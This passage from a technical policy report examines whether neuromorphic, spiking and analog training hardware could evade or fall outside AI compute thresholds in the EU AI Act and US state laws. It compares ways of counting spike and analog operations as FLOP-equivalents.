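(1/β) × [∂F/∂θ after the nudge − ∂F/∂θ before it].

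Equilibrium propagation adjusts each weight using only information available at that weight's location. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) applied the method to a 10-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. The network's top five guesses missed the right label for 13.23% of images, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. This was the method's first success on full-size ImageNet, but the researchers simulated the network on GPUs. Experiments with real resistors and memristors have remained very small.

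Al Mubasher and Awad report that another method, product feedback alignment, came even closer to backpropagation on ImageNet, with 69.30% accuracy compared with 69.69%. It sends errors back through separate feedback weights, so it still needs a backward pass. Methods that rely more strictly on local information have worked on smaller tasks. Al Mubasher and Awad conclude in their survey that large spiking networks therefore still train on GPUs.

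### Training in analog memory

Wu and colleagues survey earlier analog training experiments and find that most involved no more than a few million parameters. Tiki-Taka, a well-known family of methods, reduces the bias from uneven steps by collecting gradients in one array of devices and periodically transferring the result to a second array that holds the weights. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) describes a related method that spreads each weight over several arrays and does well on standard image classification.

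Wu and colleagues use a hybrid design in which analog arrays compute Wx and Wᵀδ, while digital circuits compute the weight gradient and run the optimizer. A digital buffer adds up each weight's small changes, and the controller pulses the device only when they amount to a full step. The team simulated transformers with 6.8 to 123.6 million parameters, using measured properties of a lithium-based memory device. Loss fell with model size at nearly the same rate as in digital training (as N^−0.231, compared with N^−0.238), although the analog models did worse at every size.

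This division of labor limits how much analog hardware could reduce the arithmetic in training. The weight gradient is one of the three equal products, so a third of the main arithmetic stays digital. Even if the analog operations counted for nothing, the total would fall by at most a factor of three. A run of 10^26 operations would still include about 3 × 10^25 digital ones, which is above the EU's threshold. The team also did not model the energy or area of the simulated chips' 16-bit input converters and 9-bit output converters.

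The table compares these results with a training run of 10^26 operations. The entry for Wu and colleagues is based on an assumed 20 tokens per parameter, the usual interpretation of the scaling rule they followed.

| Work | Network | What did the training | Operations (approx.) | Factor below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, *SpikingBrain* | 7 billion parameters, converted from Qwen | MetaX GPUs | 6 × 10^21 | 16,000 |
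| Saunders and colleagues | 2.44 billion parameters, from scratch | GPUs | 10^20 | 1 million |
| Wu and colleagues | 123.6 million parameters | Simulated analog arrays | 2 × 10^18 | 50 million |
| Renner and colleagues | Three-layer digit classifier | Loihi | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Béna and colleagues | 960-weight classifier | SpiNNaker2 | 3 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^15 |

### The case for optimism

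Optimists can argue that brain-like learning has never been fairly tested. Al Mubasher and Awad borrow the idea of a "hardware lottery", in which research ideas succeed partly because they suit the hardware available at the time. GPUs are good at the dense matrix multiplication that backpropagation needs but bad at sparse, local updates, so few researchers have been able to test brain-like methods at scale. Kerjan and colleagues also infer from their ImageNet result that the main obstacle may lie more in the physical systems people have tried than in equilibrium propagation itself.

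Some evidence also suggests large energy savings when learning does fit on the chip. *All On-Board* (2026) describes a Loihi 2 system that learned to balance a pole on a simulated cart, with both the learning and the simulation running on the chip. It reports over 1,000 times the energy efficiency of a laptop processor. That figure appears to leave out the conventional cores on the same board, which did no measurable work but still used 90.5 microjoules per action. The laptop processor used 7,024, so the advantage with those cores included is still large but less than 78 times. Training runs succeeded less often on Loihi 2, but it needed only about half as long to produce the same number of successful agents.

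Geoffrey Hinton makes a more radical argument with his idea of "mortal computation", which Izzo and colleagues endorse. A mortal network learns on one piece of analog hardware and is lost when that hardware fails, because its weights work only with that hardware's quirks. Giving up exact copies would allow much cheaper and less uniform components, and Hinton thinks this may be the only route to large, energy-efficient networks. But without exact copies, developers would lose a main tool of frontier training, in which thousands of identical copies learn from different data and pool their gradients.

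Machine size is only part of the problem. Nobody has a learning method that would make use of a frontier-scale neuromorphic system. At its full rate of 380 trillion synapses per second, Hala Point could do the arithmetic for the Loihi digit experiment in well under a second. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 17,000 such machines for three months. If Intel's headline performance figure reflected useful work, about 630 would be enough, and a government or large company could conceivably build that many.

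Al Mubasher and Awad say they would change their minds if a strictly local method matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or GPT-class language modeling, using comparable training compute. Such a result, especially on a physical chip, would be the clearest early warning of Grade 3.

### Sample generation in reinforcement learning

Training now includes some inference, so inference-only chips could do part of the work. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model writes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and backpropagation makes the successful ones more likely. Writing the attempts, known as rollout, is inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers use the same software for rollout as for serving customers, and have to generate fresh attempts as the model changes.

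*SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollout can take up to 70% of computational resources when attempts can run to 16,000 tokens, and that memory bandwidth is the main limit on rollout speed. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), which describes a trillion-parameter reasoning model, also says that rollout often takes a large percentage of training resources. NorthPole's on-chip memory addresses the memory bandwidth bottleneck.

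If rollout makes up a share s of the cost and a new chip does it k times more cheaply, the new cost is

(1 − s) + s/k

of the old one. With s = 0.7 and k = 10, the reinforcement-learning stage costs 37% as much as before. Even free rollouts would leave 30%, along with all of the initial training on text. Moving rollout to neuromorphic chips could therefore cut the GPU work in this stage by a factor of about three. That matters for a developer just above a threshold, but it is tiny compared with the gaps in the table.

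The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because developers can generate thousands of attempts at once, in the large batches that suit GPUs. A low-latency chip would help most towards the end of a batch, when only a few long attempts are still running.

The chip also has to take new weights after every update. Digital on-chip memory can do this quickly, but a reinforcement-learning run leaves no time for the long fine-tuning that IBM's 4-bit Granite model needed. Without that fine-tuning, the chip would generate attempts from a slightly different model than the one being trained. Memristors would wear with each rewrite. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes analog chips with a single fixed model built in, so they could not be used in such a run.

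### Learning after deployment

On-chip learning raises the opposite problem, because training may continue after the developer releases the model. Kashif and colleagues argue that audits and certificates become obsolete when a chip keeps changing its own weights. They also worry about consent and bias when a system learns continuously from its surroundings, since there is no fixed dataset to document.

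Current neuromorphic chips can learn only in a limited way. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes a system that recognizes new categories by storing a typical example of each. The full method keeps refining these examples, but it ran only in simulation because of limits in Loihi 2's software. The version that ran on the chip stores each example once and never adjusts it.

Adapting a language model on analog hardware looks more practical than training one from scratch. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) simulated adapting Llama 3 8B with six of its layers partly on analog arrays. They froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added ones. With realistic input noise, the adapted model scored about 44 out of 100 on a question-answering measure, compared with 48 without it. When the system discarded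 weight changes too small for the devices, the noise-free score fell to 35.5. Two quite different optimizers gave exactly that score, which suggests that hardly any of their changes reached the weights.

Such learning adds little to a model's operation count. Hala Point, processing synapses at full speed for a year, would perform about 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly a four-hundredth of the EU threshold. A million small devices could together exceed the threshold, but each would be adapting its own copy of the model, and combining what they learned would again require exchanging gradients or weights. Continual learning is therefore an unlikely way to build a frontier model unnoticed. However, it can still change how a model behaves after its safety tests, using far too little compute to reach any threshold.

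## What the threshold laws count as an operation

Neuromorphic training could stay below a compute threshold because it takes few operations, or because the law does not count the operations it performs. Whether the law counts them depends on the wording of each statute, which differs between the European Union and the United States.

### The wording of each law

The EU AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. The official text of *Article 3* on the AI Act Service Desk defines one as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". It describes floating-point numbers as real numbers that computers typically represent as an integer of fixed precision scaled by a power of a fixed base. For example, a computer might store 0.375 as 3 × 2^−3. Under *Article 51*, on the same site, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra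 duties, once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the updated copy of *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu has the same definition.

American texts are broader. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". California used the same phrase in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). California's count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

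New York began with a more open definition. An early State Senate text of its RAISE Act referred to "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations only as examples. FRB Law's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes the same wording in the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The amended version, *S. 8828*, uses California's phrase instead.

| Law | What it counts | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
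|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Floating-point operations | 10^25 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Integer or floating-point operations | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Integer or floating-point operations | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Computational operations | 10^26, and over $100 million in compute costs | Replaced in March 2026 |
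| New York RAISE Act, amended | Integer or floating-point operations | 10^26 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

Federal law could override both states' laws. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (March 2026) described a state-led approach "in the absence of federal legislation." Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, predicted that the Trump administration would challenge state AI rules. The administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress to override a state statute.

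### Three test cases

Suppose a developer trains a frontier model on a spiking chip that adds integers, on an analog crossbar, or on GPUs that simulate spikes in floating-point arithmetic.

The spiking chip mostly performs additions. If the weights are integers, California's and New York's wording plainly covers these additions, but the EU definition, read literally, covers none of them.

The European Commission could contest that reading. The definition describes how computers "typically" represent floating-point numbers, so arguably it doesn't matter how a particular chip stores its numbers. The integer 3, for example, fits the description because it equals 3 × 2^0. But on this view, the term would cover almost every number in a computer.

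The analog crossbar is harder to fit into any of the laws. It produces nothing countable until a converter reads each output wire. A crossbar with 256 input wires and 256 output wires would produce 256 readings in place of 65,536 multiply-accumulates. New York's original phrase might have covered the array itself, because a "computational operation" need not involve a particular type of number, but someone would still have had to decide what counted as one operation.

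In practice, analog training would probably still do some arithmetic digitally. In Wu and colleagues' hybrid design, a third of the operations are digital. If those used floating-point numbers, they would put a run of 10^26 operations over the EU threshold but not the American ones. The EU law has the narrower definition of an operation but would still cover the run because its threshold is ten times lower.

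All of the laws cover GPU simulations of spiking networks, which include SpikingBrain and the other large spiking models. The GPU usually multiplies by zero where no spike arrives, and those multiplications are floating-point operations too. *A Time-Variant Spiking Neuron from a Unified State-Dynamics Perspective* (2026) similarly counts dense arithmetic, with no reduction for missing spikes, when it reports how much computation spiking networks use.

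The gap in the EU definition extends beyond neuromorphic chips. A literal count would also miss training done on a GPU in integer arithmetic. In another respect the definition is too broad, since "assignment" includes merely storing a floating-point number, which nobody counts as training compute.

### Literal and purposive readings

A purposive reading interprets a law according to what it is meant to achieve. Article 51 refers to the "amount of computation" used for training, "measured in" floating-point operations. The floating-point operation could therefore be a unit that applies to any kind of computation, just as engineers can rate an electric motor in horsepower. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading because it describes training compute as an approximation of a model's capabilities and includes computation from all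 activities intended to enhance them before deployment.

The state laws allow a similar argument, because they refer to a "quantity of computing power" greater than a set number of operations. California officials have also used the terms loosely. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis of an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, abbreviated "integer or floating-point operations" as FLOP.

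A developer would have good replies. In the EU, it could point out that legislators chose to define the unit, and that the American order had already included integers before they settled the final text. It could also argue that a company facing fines should be able to tell in advance which operations count. In New York, it could point out that the legislature removed the open-ended phrase. The state could answer that it was only copying California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version conforms to California's definition of covered models.

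California's findings weaken the case for reading its law very broadly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) states that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may become dangerous in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A court could infer that lawmakers meant to deal with such changes themselves.

The argument from the laws' purpose is stronger for counting integer additions as operations than for counting analog currents, because a regulator can count additions one by one but would need an agreed way to convert currents into a number of operations.

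In the EU, only the European Commission enforces these duties. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the interpretation it will enforce, but they do not bind developers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court normally considers a provision's wording, context and purpose together, so it would not necessarily adopt the literal reading.

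State courts would settle the American cases. In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services can first issue rules to implement the act, possibly including a method for counting operations. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to developers whose group revenue exceeds $500 million a year, so a neuromorphic start-up would not face them, however the courts defined an operation. California's attorney general enforces SB 53 in a similar way.

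### How the Commission estimates training compute

The European Commission lets developers choose any estimation method that they believe is accurate to within 30%. Its guidelines describe two. The hardware-based method uses

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of GPUs "or other hardware units", L is the training time in seconds, H is each unit's peak speed in FLOP/s, and U is the average share of that speed in use.

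This works normally for spiking models trained on GPUs. In one example, the guidelines assume 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilization for an Nvidia A100. SpikingBrain2.0 took at most 7,000 A100 hours to train, which comes to about 4 × 10^21 operations under the same assumptions.

A chip without floating-point circuits has a floating-point rate, H, of zero, so the formula gives zero however long training lasts. A developer could instead use the manufacturer's rating for other kinds of operation, but Intel's two published rates for Hala Point differ by a factor of 26. Analog arrays have no natural value for H either.

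The architecture-based method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each forward and backward pass. For large, dense transformers, the guidelines simplify this to

C ≈ 6PD,

which is the 6ND rule in different letters. Hardware does not appear in it. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, comes to 1.2 × 10^26 operations whether it learns on GPUs, spiking chips or crossbars. On an integer-only chip, the hardware-based method would give zero for the same run.

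The short formula assumes backpropagation through a dense transformer, but a local learning rule may have no backward pass. For other designs, the guidelines call for an estimate of the operations "performed", which suggests that additions skipped because no spike arrived would not count. The guidelines also require developers to count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision, but do not mention integers.

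For conventional models the two methods roughly agree. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's research centre, reports that they differ by a factor of about 1.4 across 23 estimates. It recommends combining the two results with a harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). That would be a poor rule for neuromorphic chips, because a hardware estimate of zero makes the mean zero.

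Erben and colleagues also favor large discounts for some low-precision models. For BitNet, a language-model design with one-bit weights, they suggest that the factor of 6 could fall as low as 0.16. A run of 10^26 operations by the usual formula would then count as about 2.7 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold. But they derived the discount from a drop in energy use, from 7.66 picojoules to 0.20. Replacing each multiply-accumulate with one addition would only halve the number of operations.

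Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer who starts from existing weights should count the compute used to train them. So a company that trained a large model on GPUs and then converted it to a spiking model would still count the original training compute. For distillation, however, the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher model. The total for BiSpikCLM, the spiking model that learned from a conventional teacher, would therefore leave out the teacher's training compute.

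### Models that keep learning after release

Recital 111 refers to computation "prior to deployment", but the European Commission treats later development by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Developers below the threshold should keep monitoring their compute after release and notify the Commission if the total crosses 10^25.

A chip that learns by itself on a customer's device fits this scheme less well. The guidelines apply different rules when another party modifies a model, but they do not make clear whether a customer's robot learning from its surroundings counts as such a modification. New York's act counts modifications "the developer applies", so it is similarly unclear whether the act covers this kind of learning.

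Both estimation methods also depend on telling training apart from ordinary use. If a chip learns continuously, the hardware-based method would have to count all its operating time, and the architecture-based method would count every input as a training pass. But this learning adds so few operations that it would push a model over the threshold only if the model were already very close to it. Providers of models above the threshold have to assess risks throughout the model's lifecycle, however little compute the later learning uses.

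### Are the thresholds "inapplicable"?

Kashif and colleagues call compute thresholds "inapplicable" because tasks on event-driven hardware "use minimal FLOPs". They treat two problems as one. If a law leaves out integer additions, legislators can add them to the definition. If a new learning method needs far fewer operations of any kind (Grade 3), the threshold still applies but is too high to cover the model.

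Their evidence doesn't establish either problem, because it comes from inference on NorthPole, which uses integer arithmetic without spikes, whereas the thresholds count training operations. They also estimate from "synaptic events" that NorthPole needed about a hundredth of the H100's operations. But NorthPole ran the same model as the GPUs, so it would have performed roughly the same number of multiply-accumulates per token.

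The paper also gives the 2023 order's threshold as 10^26 FLOPs, but the order counted integer operations too, which would have brought many spiking chips within its scope. The paper lists the order among binding laws, although President Trump had revoked it a year before the paper appeared.

The compute thresholds can fairly be called "inapplicable" to an integer-only spiking chip under a literal EU count, and to the analog part of a crossbar under any of the current laws. They do apply to integer spiking chips under California's law and New York's amended act, and to spiking models trained on GPUs under all of the current laws. Even a literal count of zero would not fully exempt a model in the EU, because the Commission can also classify models by their capabilities.

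## Converting spikes and analog signals into FLOP-equivalents

Even a law that covered every kind of operation would need a rule for counting spikes and analog currents, and that rule can determine whether the law applies. For a single spiking training run, plausible rules give totals from 3.6 × 10^24 to 7.2 × 10^25 operations, a range that includes the EU threshold of 10^25. The European Commission expects estimates of training compute to be accurate to within 30%.

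Methods for counting operations aren't fully settled on conventional chips either. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out that some software tools count a multiply-add as one operation, while GPU specifications usually count it as two. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that a FLOP is becoming an inconsistent unit as chips diverge in number formats, memory and basic operations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identifies only two earlier sets of open guidelines, one of them from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

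### Three ways to count

The executed count is the number of operations a chip performs, excluding those it skips because no spike arrived. The dense-equivalent count is the number a conventional network of the same shape would perform without skipping any. The capability-equivalent count is the amount of conventional computation needed to achieve the same performance.

Suppose a layer connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs, and 100 of the inputs fire once. The chip performs 100,000 additions, which is the executed count. A conventional layer would perform a million multiply-accumulates, so the dense-equivalent count is 2 million operations. If a conventional layer with only 300,000 connections would do the job equally well, the capability-equivalent count is 600,000.

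The gap between executed and dense-equivalent counts can be large. *TONUS* (2025) describes a network for estimating human poses, with a spiking part designed for Loihi 2. An equivalent dense network would need about 26 times as many operations on average. In Intel's test of Hala Point, the pruned, mostly inactive network required only about one in 100 of the operations a dense network would need. If the headline figure of 20 quadrillion operations per second is the dense-equivalent rate for that network, the executed rate was about 0.2 quadrillion.

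### Replacing multiplications with spikes

*SPEAR* (2025), which describes a method for removing connections from spiking networks, gives the usual formula for synaptic operations:

synaptic operations = Σ_k s_k × c_k,

where s_k is the number of times neuron k fires and c_k is the number of connections leading out of it. If the network runs for T time steps and each neuron fires in a fraction r of them, then s_k is T × r for every neuron. The total is T × r times the number of connections. A conventional network performs one multiply-accumulate per connection, so

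one multiply-accumulate becomes T × r accumulations.

At a firing rate of 10%, a spiking network with 4 time steps replaces each multiply-accumulate with 0.4 additions on average. With 20 time steps, it needs 2 additions and no longer saves any operations, even if a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations.

Developers can't always choose a small T, because fewer time steps often mean lower numerical precision. A neuron that conveys information only by how many times it spikes can signal five values in 4 time steps (0 to 4 spikes). To match the 256 values of an 8-bit number, it would need 255 time steps, and at a firing rate of 10% each multiply-accumulate would become 25.5 additions. Codes that also use the timing of spikes can represent the same number of values in fewer steps.

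### A training run near the EU threshold

By the 6ND rule, a conventional model with 2 × 10^11 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens needs

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations,

or 9 × 10^24 multiply-accumulates.

Suppose a developer trains a spiking network of the same shape, with 4 time steps per token and a firing rate of 10%. If the backward pass is as sparse as the forward pass, counting only executed operations gives 4 × 0.1 × 9 × 10^24 = 3.6 × 10^24 additions. Other counting rules give much higher totals for the same run.

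| Counting rule | Total operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Executed additions, one operation each | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Executed additions, two operations each | 7.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Conventional network of the same shape, one pass per token | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Every connection at every time step, one operation each | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Every connection at every time step, two operations each | 7.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

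The low totals depend heavily on the assumption about the backward pass. Training uses three matrix products. Two of them, the layer's output and the weight gradient, take spikes as inputs, so the chip can skip every connection where no spike arrived. The third sends errors back through the weights, and with surrogate gradients these errors are ordinary numbers that can be non-zero even for neurons that did not fire. If the chip has to compute the third product in full at each of the 4 time steps, it takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which alone exceeds the EU threshold. EventProp, which sends errors back only when neurons fired, comes closer to the simplified assumption, but researchers have used it only on small networks.

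The two dense-equivalent totals, 1.8 × 10^25 and 7.2 × 10^25, differ because "a conventional network of the same shape" could mean one pass per token or one pass per time step. There is a reasonable case for counting one pass when the time steps repeat the same token. The extra steps then mainly add numerical precision, and regulators don't normally count a higher-precision operation as more than one operation. If each time step brings new data, such as the next few milliseconds of sound, the regulator should count it separately.

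### What a regulator would have to fix

The largest differences come from skipped zeros. Developers of conventional models already leave some skipped work out of their compute counts. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, and *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) counts its training compute as 6 times the active parameters times the tokens. The developer of a spiking network could ask for the same treatment. But the designer of a mixture-of-experts model typically sets the number of active parameters in advance, whereas a spiking network's firing rate depends on its data and changes as it learns.

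That matters because developers need to know before training whether they will cross a threshold. Lennart Heim's *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists this advance knowledge as one of the main advantages of using training compute. It also says that cloud providers could verify a customer's total without seeing the model. Neither advantage applies well to the executed count. A provider can record how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but would need records of the network's internal activity to check how many operations the chips skipped.

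The executed count also depends on the hardware. A GPU that simulates the same spiking network usually multiplies by the zeros, so it would perform 7.2 × 10^25 operations where the neuromorphic chip performs 3.6 × 10^24. The finished models could be identical, and so equally dangerous, but only the GPU run would exceed the EU threshold. The problem isn't confined to neuromorphic hardware, because GPUs can also skip some zeros. *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* (Verhelst, Benini and Verma, 2025) explains that GPUs can save work when at least two of every four values are zero.

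The regulator also has to decide whether to count an addition without a multiplication as one operation or two. Counting it as one is literally correct, while counting it as two treats each synaptic operation as a replacement for a full multiply-accumulate. The choice changes the total by at most a factor of two. Loihi 2's graded spikes require a multiplication as well as an addition, so they should count as two either way.

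Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* recommends counting all operations equally, whether integer or floating-point and whatever their precision. Heim similarly advises the EU to write "operations" instead of naming a particular type. Counting them equally is simple, but it makes estimates based on a chip's peak speed depend on the chosen precision. According to DeBole and colleagues, a rack of 288 NorthPole cards can perform 60 quadrillion operations per second at 8 bits, 115 quadrillion at 4 bits and 230 quadrillion at 2 bits. Multiplying each rate by its bit width gives nearly the same result, which is why US export rules weight a chip's speed this way.

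Neuron updates matter much less at the scale of the compute thresholds. For each neuron at each time step, the chip applies the leak, adds the input and compares the result with the firing threshold, which we can count as three operations. If each neuron in the example run has 10,000 incoming connections, the network has about 20 million neurons, and updating them in the forward pass takes about 3.6 × 10^21 operations, a thousandth of the executed count.

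### NeuroBench as a possible standard

The neuromorphic field already has a common set of measures in *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that researchers from many universities and companies, including Intel, designed together. It has one track for algorithms, regardless of hardware, and another for complete systems.

The algorithm track reports three numbers for each run of a network: dense operations, effective multiply-accumulates and effective accumulates. An operation is effective if its weight and incoming value are both non-zero. The software counts them by setting every non-zero weight and every non-zero value to 1, running the network and adding up the outputs. To count dense operations, it also sets the zeros to 1. An operation counts as an accumulate if its input can only be −1, 0 or 1, and otherwise as a multiply-accumulate.

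Counting operations per run can be misleading when one network runs more often than another. In one task, networks had to recognize spoken keywords in one-second recordings. The spiking network performed 365,000 additions per run, while the conventional network performed 7.85 million effective multiply-accumulates. But the spiking network ran 200 times per recording, once for every 5 milliseconds of sound, and the conventional network ran once. The spiking network therefore performed 73 million additions per recording, about nine times the conventional network's number of multiply-accumulates. It was also less accurate on the initial set of words (93.5%, compared with 97.1%).

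We can also use the keyword network to check the T × r formula. On average, 8.4% of its neurons were active at each of the 200 time steps. With 3.39 million dense operations per step, the formula predicts 57 million additions, about a fifth fewer than Yik and colleagues measured. The formula assumes that active neurons have as many connections as quiet ones, which need not be true.

The error can be much larger. In a conventional network that detected cars and pedestrians, 63% of the neurons' outputs were zero, but 87% of the dense operations remained. Yik and colleagues explain that normalization layers, which rescale values before the next multiplication, had turned many zeros into non-zero numbers. Neurons that were often active also tended to have more connections. A regulator therefore can't work out how many operations were executed from a developer's reported firing rate alone.

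On another task, predicting a monkey's finger movements from its brain signals, a spiking network matched a conventional network's accuracy for one animal with 276 additions instead of 3,836 multiply-accumulates. Neuron updates matter in a network this small. At three operations for each of its 52 neurons, they would add 156 operations, increasing the count by more than half. The original NeuroBench measure left updates out, but *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* (2025) reports that the benchmark now counts them.

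NeuroBench could supply the definitions for a legal standard, along with open software that an inspector could run. It would need considerable extension to measure training compute. Its operation counts cover only the forward pass, so a regulator would have to add the backward pass and multiply by the amount of training data. Firing rates change during training, so an auditor could average them over several checkpoints. The 2023 version also assumes a digital chip that works in time steps, and leaves analog and continuous-time systems for later.

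The system track would help less with a compute threshold. It measures a complete system's accuracy, speed and energy use, and lets each team choose its own model. These measurements are useful for comparing products, but two systems can use the same energy while performing very different amounts of arithmetic.

### Counting operations in an analog array

An analog array has no individual additions to count. A simple conversion uses the array's size and the number of times the chip reads its outputs:

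operations = 2 × rows × columns × reads.

An array of 256 rows and 256 columns would count as 131,072 operations per read. The formula assumes the network uses the whole array. In an example from Verhelst and colleagues, a layer with 128 outputs leaves half of such an array idle. In another, the chip spends a fifth of its time loading new weights, so an estimate based on running time would be too high even when the layer fills the array.

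The precision of each memory cell matters much more. Verhelst and colleagues describe designs that feed in each input one bit at a time and spread the bits of each weight over several columns. If every cell holds one bit, multiplying 8-bit inputs by 8-bit weights takes eight reads and eight columns per weight. The array then averages only 1,024 full multiply-accumulates per read instead of 65,536. A regulator who applied the simple formula without knowing this would overstate the total by a factor of 64.

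Converters and noise limit the precision of the result. Adding up 256 products of 8-bit inputs and 8-bit weights can produce a number up to 24 bits long, because the inputs and weights contribute 8 bits each and the 256 rows contribute another 8. Practical converters usually keep far fewer. Engineers describe the effect of noise with the effective number of bits,

effective bits = (signal-to-noise ratio in decibels − 1.76) ÷ 6.02.

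A converter sold as 8-bit delivers only about 6 useful bits if the signal-to-noise ratio is 38 decibels. Noise is a particular problem for resistive memory. Verhelst and colleagues give its ratio of "off" to "on" resistance as only between 2 and 10, compared with about 10,000 for the transistors in ordinary on-chip memory. Designs that add up electric charge on metal capacitors are less noisy, and engineers have built them with more than 4,000 rows.

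If all operations count equally regardless of precision, losing bits of precision does not reduce the total. But it can inflate a count based on reads, because a chip might read the same result several times to make it more reliable. Averaging four readings halves random noise and gains about one effective bit, but it quadruples the number of reads without the network doing any more useful work.

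Counting the matrix products that the model requires, however the array computes them, would be more sensible. This is again the dense-equivalent count, which needs no information about converters or noise. Counting converter readings instead could leave out most of a training run's computation. Suppose the developer of the example model used the hybrid design of Wu and colleagues, which performs two of the three training products on analog arrays. With 256 rows, each reading replaces 256 multiply-accumulates, so the analog part would produce only about 2.3 × 10^22 readings. Adding the 6 × 10^24 digital operations gives a total of about 6 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold, although the dense-equivalent count is still 1.8 × 10^25.

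Some in-memory chips avoid the problem because they add with ordinary digital circuits, so regulators can count their operations as they would on any other digital chip.

### The hundredfold estimate for NorthPole

Kashif and colleagues estimate that NorthPole needed about a hundredth of the H100's operations, which is one of the few published conversions. They base the estimate on "synaptic events" because IBM did not report FLOP figures, but they do not show a calculation.

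The estimate is almost certainly wrong, because both systems ran the same 3-billion-parameter model. Generating a token takes about one multiply-accumulate per parameter, or 6 × 10^9 operations, on either digital chip. Attention over earlier tokens adds less than 10% at the lengths IBM tested, and the same amount on both chips.

NorthPole also has no synaptic events on which to base an estimate. *NorthPole, IBM's Latest Neuromorphic AI Hardware* quotes IBM's description of the chip as having no data-dependent conditional branching, which means it runs a fixed sequence of instructions whatever data it receives. The Next Platform quotes a similar passage about the chip's "deterministic control". A spiking chip does less work when fewer signals arrive, but zeros in the data do not shorten NorthPole's instruction sequence.

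The cards had ample capacity for the arithmetic. At 28,356 tokens per second, generating the replies took about 1.7 × 10^14 operations per second. Appuswamy and colleagues included the time spent reading prompts in that rate, and the prompts were as long as the replies, so the total was about twice as high. At DeBole and colleagues' 4-bit rate, 16 cards can perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, so the test used roughly 5% of their peak.

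The difference was in the energy used for each operation. Dividing each chip's energy per token by 6 × 10^9 operations gives about 4 picojoules per operation for NorthPole and 287 for the H100 serving one user. Kashif and colleagues give the 72.7-fold energy advantage just before their estimate, and may have mistaken the energy saving for a reduction in arithmetic.

Lower precision doesn't justify the estimate either, because weighting each operation by the bit width of its activations would reduce NorthPole's total by a factor of only about four. The chip is fast and efficient, but that is no reason to think a FLOP-based rule would undercount its work a hundredfold.

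### Measuring performance in FLOP

To find a capability-equivalent FLOP count, researchers would train a series of conventional models and plot how their loss falls as training compute rises. They would then measure the neuromorphic model's loss and use the plot to find how much compute a conventional model needs to reach the same loss.

The capability-equivalent count can be lower than the other counts. The spiking language models that Saunders and colleagues trained needed about 14 times as much compute as a transformer with the same performance. If the same ratio applied to the example run, its capability-equivalent count would be about 1.3 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold. The ratio would probably be smaller at that scale, because the penalty for spiking shrank as the models grew.

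The main advantage of the capability-equivalent count is that it would detect a Grade 3 breakthrough. If a brain-like learning method used 10^24 additions to match a conventional model trained with 10^26 operations, the executed count would be below both the EU threshold of 10^25 and the American thresholds of 10^26, and the dense-equivalent count might be too, but the capability-equivalent count would be 10^26. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* describes a similar problem with conventional models. If training after the initial stage keeps producing large gains for little compute, a future model could far exceed the capabilities a threshold was meant to capture while using a fraction of the compute.

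But small errors in measured performance become large errors in estimated compute. If loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, a 5% error in the loss changes the estimate by a factor of about 2.7. The estimate also depends on the task. Yik and colleagues compared two small networks that predicted chaotic series of numbers. On the series for which they had tuned the networks, one network came close to the other's accuracy with a fourteenth of the operations, but its error was clearly higher on most of the harder series.

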